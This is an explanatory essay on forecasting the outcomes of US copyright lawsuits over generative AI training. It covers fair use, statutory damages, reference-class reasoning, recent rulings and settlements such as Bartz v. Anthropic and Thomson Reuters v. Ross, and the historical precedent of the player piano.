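# Using Past Copyright Fights to Forecast Generative AI Lawsuits

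## What exactly is being forecast, and what is a reference class?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. Developers train a model by running a very large collection of existing works through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts those works well. Many of the works are under copyright. Since the chatbot ChatGPT launched in late 2022, authors, news publishers, record companies and artists have sued developers in US courts for copying without permission, and the developers have mostly replied that the law allows it.

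Publishers, investors and entrants in forecasting tournaments want to know how the copyright lawsuits over generative AI will end. Many of them reason from older fights over player pianos, video recorders, the file-sharing service Napster or Google's scanning of library books. To judge such a forecast, readers need to know a little copyright law and which outcome the forecaster means, because "how will the lawsuits resolve?" covers several questions that can have different answers.

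### Three acts a developer may be sued over

A copyright owner holds several exclusive rights, and the right to make copies matters most here. To make a case of infringement, the owner has to show a valid copyright and the copying of original parts of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, goes through the making of an AI product step by step and identifies several separate points at which a developer may infringe.

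The developer first has to obtain the works. Its engineers download them, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them into subsets, making copies at each step. Almost no one who commented to the Office disputed that this involves the owner's right to control copying. The source of the copies is also an issue, since a developer may have bought a book, scraped it from an open website or taken it from a pirate library.

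Next, during training, the developer copies the collection onto fast storage, and the software reproduces works in batches as the model processes them. It is harder to say whether the finished weights also contain copies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told the Office that weights are only long strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships. Media and music companies pointed to models that reproduce articles and lyrics almost word for word. The Office took a middle position, reasoning that if a model can reproduce a training example that the user did not supply in the prompt, the expression must be somewhere in the weights. If so, a company that only downloads and uses someone else's trained model may be infringing too.

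Users have also obtained near-exact film stills, protected characters and passages of news stories from AI products, and the Copyright Office thought such outputs likely to infringe. It separately considered retrieval, in which some products look up articles when answering and feed the text to the model. This makes new copies long after training has ended, which worries news publishers a good deal.

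An owner can sue over any of these acts without suing over the rest. In the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), for example, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over how it had acquired their books and over its use of them in training, but they did not allege that Claude gave users infringing text. Judge William Alsup wrote that if the outputs had been infringing, the authors "would have a different case". His ruling is therefore evidence about acquisition and training, but very weak evidence about how a judge would treat a chatbot that recites newspaper articles.

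### Fair use and the price of losing

The developers' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The defendant carries the burden of proving it. In *Limitations on exclusive rights*, a section of the U.S. Code that dates from 1976, Congress told judges to weigh at least four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
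2. The nature of the copied work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, which courts measure against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Lawyers in the AI cases argue mostly about the first and fourth fair use factors. Under the first, they argue about whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds a new purpose or character to what the defendant copied. Under the fourth, they argue about market harm. The simplest kind is a lost sale, when a reader who has the copy does not buy the book. Owners also claim lost licence fees, and some argue that large numbers of AI-made works hurt the market for human ones even if no output copies anything, a theory called market dilution. Alsup rejected dilution and compared it to a complaint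 about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Days later, another judge of the same court treated it as a possible form of harm but found that the plaintiffs before him had failed to prove it, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) recounts.

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. The House committee behind the 1976 text wrote that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and that courts must decide each case on its own facts. *Bartz* is an unusually clear example because the defendant, the authors and several of the books were the same throughout, and only the use changed the answer. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, had also bought and scanned millions of print books, and had trained on selections from both collections. Alsup considered each use separately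 and found that every factor except the second favoured Anthropic for the training copies, but all four went against it for the pirated copies it kept as a permanent library.

Alsup ruled at summary judgment, a stage before trial at which a judge decides an issue if no material fact is in dispute. The party that asks for the ruling must win even when the judge reads the evidence in its opponent's favour. Only Anthropic had asked, so when Alsup refused its request on the pirated library, he left those copies for trial and did not yet give the authors a judgment. A forecaster who tallies rulings has to remember that a defendant denied summary judgment has not necessarily lost.

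Such a trial is frightening because of the size of the possible award. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), a copyright owner may choose statutory damages instead of proving actual losses. These range from $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, but can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful or fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. Because damages are counted per work, a book that a developer copied thousands of times in training still yields only one award.

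Judges and juries have very wide discretion within the range. Samuelson and Wheatland find that the law gives little guidance on where in the range an award should fall, and they describe the United States as an international outlier in offering such awards. Sprigman (2024) reports that in a collection of cases, the most common award was $750 per work and more than half were under $6,000, though nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000.

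Class actions multiply these sums. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if a judge certifies the group. After his fair use ruling, Alsup certified a class of authors whose books Anthropic had taken from particular pirate collections. The settlement eventually covered about 482,000 books. For that many works, a losing defendant would owe about $360 million at the ordinary minimum, about $14.5 billion at the ordinary maximum, and about $72 billion at the ceiling for wilful infringement. Few companies would let a jury choose an amount in that range if they could settle instead.

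### Four questions inside one

"How will it resolve?" can mean any of the following.

1. How will the judge rule on a given act in a given case?
2. How will the lawsuit end: in a judgment, a settlement or a dismissal?
3. What rule will the appeals courts or the Supreme Court lay down?
4. What lasting arrangement will the industry live under? Developers might use works freely, or buy private licences, or pay under a statute. One statutory option is a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work without permission at a set or regulated price.

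People often treat a court's ruling and a lawsuit's final outcome as the same thing. The EFF, a digital rights group that sides with the developers on fair use, writes that the cases can end in one of three ways: rightsholders win, everybody settles, or developers win. That describes single lawsuits fairly well, but a developer can win the ruling and then settle, as happened in *Bartz*.

In June 2025 Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use, and called it "exceedingly transformative". But the claim over the pirated library survived, and Anthropic settled it. In July 2026 a second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval to a payment of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, as AP (2026) reported. It is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Forecasts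 that the court would side with Anthropic on training and that the authors would receive money would both have been correct. The question "Will Anthropic win?" therefore has no good answer until someone writes down what counts as winning, in rules that forecasters call resolution criteria.

The third question stayed open. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and if the parties settle, no appeals court will review it. This creates a selection effect, meaning that the cases forecasters can study are not typical of all cases. If defendants tend to settle the claims that could ruin them, appellate decisions will come disproportionately from other kinds of dispute.

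The lasting arrangement need not follow the legal rule. The EFF puts the market for licensed training data at $2.5 billion, even though it maintains that the use is almost certainly fair, and says developers pay for licences to avoid future litigation. Congress could also legislate, although the Copyright Office preferred to let licensing develop without government intervention, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. A forecast of question four therefore has to account for bargaining power and politics as well as the Supreme Court's rule.

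### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster can approach any of the four questions in two broad ways. One is to study the case at hand, including the judge, the evidence, the quality of the lawyers and the wording of earlier decisions. Psychologists call this the inside view. The other is to set those details aside and ask how similar cases ended, which is the outside view. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as similar enough to learn from, and the base rate is the share of them that ended in a given way. If defendants won 30 of 100 comparable rulings, the base rate of a defence win is 30%.

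The two terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The standard illustration is a story Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’* about a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team met every Friday afternoon for about a year, producing a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and running some sample lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

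Seymour Fox, a dean of education and an expert on curricula, was on the team. Kahneman asked him to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the same stage. Fox replied, with some embarrassment, that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how the current team compared, he rated it slightly below average. The group argued for a few minutes, then carried on as before, and the book took eight years to finish.

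Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's, but he did not connect the history with the forecast until somebody asked. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. For example, to guess the height of a woman in New York, you would start with the average for women there and raise your guess if you learned that her son plays centre for his school basketball team. Fox's verdict of "below average" was this kind of adjustment.

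The story works as an illustration but is weak evidence. Fox was recalling teams from memory, without records, and Kahneman himself says that the closeness of the match was "surely a fluke". The story's ending also bears on the four questions. By the time the book was done, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book. Fox's figures were a good guide to whether and when the team would finish, but they didn't cover whether anyone would want the result, which was presumably what mattered most to the people involved.

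A reference class also needs more than one case, however well chosen. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that unaided forecasters look for an analogy that supports the forecast they already favour and then stop looking. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's decision to approve an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in the United Kingdom as the most comparable site and searched no further, although critics pointed out that it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. An advocate who claims that AI training is a repeat of Google Books, or of Napster, is forecasting in much the same way.

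### The reference class problem

A forecaster who uses many past cases has to decide which ones to include. John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any individual thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated this difficulty, known as the reference class problem, in terms of single events. Before we can assign a probability to an event, we have to place it in some class, and different classes give different probabilities.

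A novelist's suit against an AI company is a copyright suit, a dispute over a new copying technology, a case about commercial copying of whole creative works, and a class action with very large potential damages. A forecaster could choose any of these descriptions, and an advocate will naturally choose the one whose base rate favors their side.

An invented example shows why more counting does not remove the difficulty. Of 100 past fair use rulings, 60 concerned new technologies, and defendants won 36 of those, or 60%. Fifty concerned the copying of whole creative works, and defendants won 15 of those, or 30%. Twenty rulings fall in both groups, as does the new case. The base rate in the overlap need not lie between 30% and 60%. The totals are consistent with defendants having won anywhere from none to 15 of those 20 rulings, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

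The forecaster can look at just the 20 cases, but a share calculated from so few is a shaky estimate. The new suit also has further features, such as pirated sources or a chatbot that recites its training data, and matching on those would cut the 20 to three or four. If the forecaster keeps narrowing the class, it eventually contains only the new suit, whose outcome is unknown. A broader class has more cases, but they differ from the new suit in ways that may matter. The forecaster can't determine from the data alone how narrow the class should be.

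In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the reference class problem arise both for frequentism, which defines probability as a share of cases in a class, and for its main rivals, including theories that treat probability as a degree of belief. He argues that the versions of these theories that avoid the problem give up most of their guidance about what to believe. A forecaster who says "I don't use reference classes, I just think it's 70%" still has to explain why 70, and the explanation will usually appeal to how cases of some kind tend to turn out.

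Copyright adds its own difficulty because it is not always clear what counts as one case. In a table of fair use rulings, *Bartz* could count as a win for the defendant, a loss, or three separate entries, one each for the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated library. In a table of how lawsuits ended, it is a single settlement.

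## How have the AI training cases gone so far?

No court keeps a running total of the AI copyright suits, so most people rely on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which maps them. Its *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* counted 139 in US courts on August 31, 2026, nearly three times the 47 that its *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which its author keeps updating, showed in mid-August 2025. The blog's *Latest U.S. Map of All Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) showed 85 in late February and its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed 113 in late May, which means a new suit roughly every three days in the spring and every four days in the summer. At the summer's pace, the total would have passed 160 by early December. New suits were still arriving in November, when two publishers and a group of authors brought three against the companies behind the chatbot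 Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

The August map's total of 139 suits is loose. It includes suits against the pirate library Anna's Archive, shareholder suits against the directors of AI companies, and a suit in which Google is the plaintiff. Some plaintiffs also appear many times. Ted Entertainment has separate suits against Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, ByteDance, Snap, OpenAI and Apple, and an appeals ruling on any of them would probably do much to decide the rest. The suits are therefore not independent evidence for a forecaster.

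Very few of the cases have ended. The August map marks two suits as settled outright and two as settled by some of the plaintiffs. Plaintiffs have dropped about half a dozen, and the map shows one in which a judge granted a motion to dismiss. In *AI Copyright*, the law professor Contreras (2026) lists three cases in which a US trial judge had ruled on fair use in AI training by the end of July 2026: *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. These are about 2% of the suits on the map. Any base rate computed from the AI cases would therefore rest on three cases, one of which doesn't involve generative AI.

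### Ross and the judge who changed his mind

The oldest of the three cases began in May 2020, before most people had heard of generative AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material to Ross, so Ross obtained it through a contractor called LegalEase, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

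In September 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, refused both sides summary judgment on fair use and left the question to a jury. Two days before the trial, he postponed it and asked for new briefs. In February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue and ruled for Thomson Reuters, though the facts hadn't changed. His reversal suggests that no one can forecast a single fair use ruling with great confidence.

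In the second opinion, Bibas found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* reports that he compared them with Ross's training material himself, without an expert, because he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes". On the first factor, he reasoned that the use was not transformative because Ross took the headnotes to build a competing research tool. He followed *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court gave more weight to whether the copy and the original serve the same purpose. Ross had relied on older cases in which courts let software companies copy a rival's program to study it. Bibas set those aside because they concerned computer code, which the newcomer had to copy to reach the unprotected ideas underneath, whereas Ross did not need to copy the headnotes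 to reach the ideas in them.

On the fourth factor, he counted harm both to Westlaw itself and to a potential market in data for training legal AI systems. Cleary Gottlieb notes that he stressed the case did not involve generative AI.

### Bartz and Kadrey

The two generative AI rulings came from the same San Francisco courthouse two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz*, Alsup compared training a language model to an aspiring writer reading other people's books to learn to write something different. Anthropic argued that the later training excused the pirated downloads, but Alsup answered that the company had kept the books as a general collection for any future purpose, whether or not it ever trained on them. He doubted that any developer could show why it needed to pirate books it could have bought. His precedents included *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which an appeals court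 ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files.

In a third finding, Alsup held that scanning the print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, though on narrower grounds than the training. Anthropic's contractors destroyed each paper copy after scanning it, so the digital copy replaced the paper one, and the company gained only shelf space and the ability to search the books.

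In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta, which had also taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria assessed both the downloading and the training by their final purpose, because Meta downloaded the books to train on them. He found that purpose highly transformative. He therefore excused Meta's pirated copies, although the judge in the other case had sent the dispute over pirated copies to trial on broadly similar conduct.

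Chhabria then considered three ways in which Meta might have harmed the market for the books.

1. Llama might reproduce them. The evidence showed that even with prompts designed to extract text, it gave out no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.
2. The authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data. He rejected this as circular, since an owner can always say it lost the fee for the very use in dispute. Alsup had rejected the same claim, but Bibas had accepted something close to it in *Ross*.
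3. Llama might fill the market with competing books. This is market dilution, and Chhabria thought it the most promising argument by far.

Chhabria tied the theory to the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve the incentive to write. If people can use a model to produce huge numbers of novels at almost no cost, readers will buy fewer human-written ones, so fewer people will write. He reasoned that this loss counts under the fourth factor. He thought a famous novelist's readers would probably stay loyal, but an unknown writer of romances or spy stories could miss out on most of the readers they would otherwise have found.

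Alsup objected that copyright protects authors from copying but not from competition, and he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria called the comparison inapt because teaching a child to write doesn't let one person produce millions of works. The judges disagree about whether the fourth factor covers every loss that follows from the copying, or only losses caused by works similar enough to the original to replace it. No appeals court has yet decided this question for generative AI.

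The theory did not help the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, who had barely argued it and had offered no evidence of lost sales. Chhabria ruled for Meta but said the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful, only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". He expected that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Contreras summarizes the decision as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' poor lawyering. Because the case was not a class action, it settled the question only for the thirteen plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could still pursue one claim, that Meta had shared pieces of the books with other users while downloading them.

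Chhabria conceded that dilution had seldom mattered in earlier fair use decisions. He reasoned that no earlier use, whether a single new work or another digital tool, could flood a market nearly as much as language models can. If he is right, a base rate drawn from earlier technologies doesn't account for this capacity, the feature that matters most.

The table gives the side each factor favoured in the trial court rulings.

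| Ruling | Use | Purpose | Nature of work | Amount | Market | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* (2025) | Training a search tool | Owner | Developer | Developer | Owner | No |
| *Bartz* | Training a chatbot | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| *Bartz* | Scanning purchased books | Developer | Owner | Developer | Neutral | Yes |
| *Bartz* | Keeping pirated books | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | No |
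| *Kadrey* | Downloading and training | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer | Yes |

Developers have won three times and lost twice if each use of copyrighted work is counted separately. Counted by case, they have one win, one loss and one split decision. They have won both rulings on generative AI training, though one of the two judges wrote that he expects the next developer to lose. I wouldn't put much weight on any of these tallies.

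### The Third Circuit's decision

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. It was the first time a US appeals court had decided a fair use dispute over AI training. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the opinion, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and asked whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

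By her account, LegalEase and its subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions that ranged from "great" to irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. Ross then trained its software to recognise the pattern. It advertised against Westlaw by name and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained an AI search function on the same headnotes. From this she concluded that Ross had aspired to compete directly and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

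The judge also distinguished Ross's product from generative AI because it created no new expression and only returned passages from a bank of about ten million existing opinions. Lawyers can use that distinction for either side. A developer will argue that a chatbot writes new text and so has a far better claim to be transformative. An owner will argue that a program that writes articles and novels is a much stronger competitor than a search engine that only points to public court opinions.

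Both sides of the copyright debate have responded to the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby for copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's fair use analysis should worry companies defending generative AI lawsuits. Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect the reach of the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately.

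For now, the ruling's formal reach is small. The Third Circuit covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while copyright owners have brought most of the generative AI suits in California and New York, where judges may find the opinion persuasive but need not follow it. The ruling is good evidence about what happens when a developer copies a company's material to sell a rival version of that company's product, but weaker evidence about a general chatbot trained on a novel.

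### What Anthropic paid, and why

The *Bartz* settlement looks enormous or modest depending on the comparison. It covers 482,460 books. Congress's range for statutory damages gives these totals:

| Award per book | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $72.4 billion |

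Anthropic thus paid about four times the ordinary minimum, a tenth of the ordinary maximum and 2% of the maximum for willful infringement. The commonly quoted "about $3,000 per book" is the same figure rounded, before lawyers' fees are deducted from the fund. It is well within the range of awards that Sprigman found in ordinary copyright cases.

Class certification turned what would have been an ordinary award into a record sum. If the three named authors had ten books between them, losing to them would have cost Anthropic $1.5 million at the maximum for wilful infringement, a thousandth of what it eventually paid. It could easily have afforded to go to trial, lose and appeal. McKool Smith's *Updates on Key Media and Entertainment Generative AI Infringement Cases* records that Alsup certified the class in July 2025. The case then covered every eligible book that Anthropic had downloaded from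 Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Nobody had yet worked out how many of the roughly seven million copies belonged to eligible books. The final list left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time, but if all seven million had qualified, even the minimum damages would have come to $5.25 billion. The parties announced a deal about six weeks after the certification.

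A rough calculation shows why a company might settle for that amount even if it thought a disastrous verdict was very unlikely. Alsup had already rejected fair use for the pirated library, so suppose Anthropic expected to lose at trial and considered only two possible awards, the minimum of $362 million and the ceiling of $72.4 billion. The expected award reaches $1.5 billion if the ceiling has about a 1.6% chance. That percentage means little by itself, because a jury can pick any figure in between and a judge might have cut a ruinous award. But the company could hardly have survived an award in the upper part of the range, and its lenders and investors would have cared much more about that risk than about the average.

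The Anthropic settlement is poor evidence of what courts think about AI training, since Anthropic had won on that question. It is much better evidence of how defendants behave when they face a certified class, a pirated source and damages per work all at once. Those three features can help a forecaster judge whether another developer will settle. Several of the newer suits allege pirated sources and seek damages per work, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether judges will certify more classes.

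The deal was also narrow. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up claims over its past conduct. They kept their claims over what Claude writes and granted no licence for future training. Not everyone joined. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026), the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books opted out and in March 2026 sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, xAI, Perplexity and Nvidia. It was the second such suit. By paying, Anthropic removed one very large claim but probably made smaller ones look more worthwhile.

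### The music deals

Record companies settled on different terms. In 2024 the three major groups, Universal, Warner and Sony, sued two startups, Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written requests. No judge had ruled on fair use in these cases when the settlements started. Universal settled with Udio on October 29, 2025. According to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, the settlement included a payment for past use and licences for Universal's recordings and songs. The two companies planned to launch a subscription service in 2026, built on licensed music, which would reportedly include artists only if they opted in. Copyhype (2025) notes that Warner settled with Udio three weeks later and signed a similar licence. Warner then made a deal with Suno.

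That left Sony suing Udio, and Universal and Sony suing Suno. The tracker's August map still shows that two of the three plaintiffs have settled with Udio and one of the three has settled with Suno.

The *Bartz* money paid only for past copying, whereas the music deals set out how the product would work from then on, which makes them the best evidence so far about the lasting arrangement in an industry. I would be cautious about applying them to books or news. Three companies control most of the commercially valuable recordings, so a music startup can license much of what it needs in three negotiations, while a chatbot developer would have to find hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers. The startups also sell songs, as the record companies do, so the risk of losing on the fourth factor was clearer for them than it is for a general chatbot.

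### The motions now before judges

Two pending rulings could change the overall record at any time, and the bigger one is in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases and gave them to Judge Sidney Stein. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. On November 6 he accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders with an interest in the result. He had not ruled by mid-November, and no ruling has been reported since.

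The stakes are larger than in *Bartz*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works the publishers assert at 10.8 million. At the statutory minimum of $750 each, damages would come to $8.1 billion. The true minimum may be far lower, because the statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work, and the defendants will surely argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation.

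OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The news organisations reply, in Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, that the companies want to copy whole articles freely. The two sides also rely on different precedents, as the Copyright Alliance's amicus brief (2026) shows. It sorts the older cases on the defendants' side into four groups: Google Books, the image search engines, *Google v. Oracle* (a Supreme Court decision on copied software code) and the reverse engineering cases that Bibas had rejected in *Ross*. The Alliance tries to distinguish all four, argues that *Warhol* has undermined them, and relies instead on *Texaco* and the growing trade in training licences. It also attacks *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

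Stein will also have to address the dilution theory, which several briefs on OpenAI's side attack. Unlike the *Kadrey* plaintiffs, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have had more than a year to gather evidence with Chhabria's opinion to guide them. This is the main reason to doubt that Meta's win predicts one for OpenAI.

The US Justice Department has sided with the developers, telling Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Stein need not defer to the department. The brief is perhaps more useful as a sign that the present administration would resist a statute that makes developers pay.

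The other pending ruling is in San Jose, where Judge Eumi Lee is hearing *Concord v. Anthropic*. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' March 2026 motion, which covers 499 songs and challenges both the training and the lyrics that Claude gives users. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* never raised the question about outputs.

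Anthropic responds, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), that training on lyrics is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear because they type the requests. It also said it had no particular need for these lyrics among so much other text. The publishers reply, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), that if Anthropic didn't need the songs, it had no justification for taking them.

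A judge's remarks at a hearing can be an unreliable basis for a forecast, as Lee's two hearings show. On October 21 she appeared open to the fair use defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She did not rule at either hearing.

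Anthropic could owe at most about $75 million in statutory damages for the 499 songs in this case. That may be why the case has reached a fair use motion while the book claims ended in a settlement. The publishers also have a much bigger suit over more than 20,000 songs, in which they seek $3 billion, or $150,000 a song. On November 4 the judge dismissed that suit's claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* adds that the publishers may amend their complaint and try again, so a tally should not yet count the dismissal as a win for the developer.

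### Germany and Britain

Courts abroad have also issued a few decisions, under statutes that list specific exceptions rather than providing a general fair use defence. On November 11, 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its suit against OpenAI, as Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* reports. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that its weights therefore contained copies of them, which Germany's exception for text and data mining did not cover. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, whereas Anthropic wants Lee to hold users responsible.

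A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about model weights. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim over training during the trial because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. The judge rejected this argument because the weights did not store the photographs. Getty won only a small part of its case, over trade marks that appeared in some images.

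Neither decision helps much in predicting how an American judge will weigh the four fair use factors. They are more relevant to whether a trained model contains the works it learned from. US courts also have to decide that question, and the answer depends partly on the evidence about each model. For example, ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of the nine songs, while Getty did not show that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs.

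## What happened with player pianos, cable television and photocopying?

The Munich and London courts disagreed about whether a file that only a machine can read contains a copy of a work. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1908 about rolls of perforated paper for player pianos. The roll makers won, but a year later Congress made them pay composers. Much the same happened with cable television between 1960 and 1976, when the companies won in court and Congress then made them pay. People who expect a compulsory licence for AI training usually have these two fights in mind. They less often mention the fight over photocopying, which did not end in a compulsory licence.

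### Player pianos

A player piano uses air pressure to play music from a paper roll. As the roll passes over a row of air ducts, each hole opens a duct and sounds a note. In 1902 Americans owned at least 70,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls. A manufacturer could buy one copy of a song's sheet music, cut a master roll from it and sell thousands of rolls without paying the composer.

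Composers had already lost in the lower courts. In 1888 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled against the songwriter Harry Kennedy, who had sued over a roll of his "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone". In 1901 a court in Washington ruled the same way on songs recorded on wax cylinders, as *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) recounts.

The bandleader and march composer John Philip Sousa then took the composers' case to the public. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, Sousa (1906) predicted that children would stop practising once a machine could play for them, and that amateur musicians and their teachers would disappear. He also worried that the "national chest" would shrink. He complained that manufacturers sold his marches "without a penny of remuneration" and warned that unpaid composers might stop writing.

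Sousa's essay "The Menace of Mechanical Music" was part of a lobbying campaign. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, describes how the composer Victor Herbert organised his colleagues behind a new copyright bill and recruited Sousa as its celebrity spokesman. Sousa told Congress in June 1906 that composers deserved payment, but this didn't persuade the press, so he wrote for magazines and stressed the threat to home music-making. He had a financial interest in amateurs, who bought his sheet music and then came to his concerts, or vice versa.

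Meanwhile a test case was on its way to the Supreme Court. White-Smith, a music publisher, had sued Apollo, which sold player pianos and rolls, over the songs "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The publisher argued that copyright protected the melody in whatever form someone recorded it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co*, which dates from February 24, 1908, Justice Day disagreed, for four main reasons:

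1. The statute dealt with tangible things. It required owners to deposit copies in Washington, for example, and set penalties per sheet. It gave no separate protection to the idea in the composer's head.
2. A copy of a song was "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music, so Day treated a roll as a machine part.
3. If rolls were copies, so were the cylinders of music boxes, and he doubted that Congress had meant to let composers suppress those.
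4. Congress had amended the copyright law several times since the earlier rulings and had left them alone.

Day accepted that manufacturers were using songs without paying for them, but he thought only Congress could change that. Justice Holmes concurred reluctantly. He thought anything that mechanically reproduced the sounds ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should say so if the statute was too narrow.

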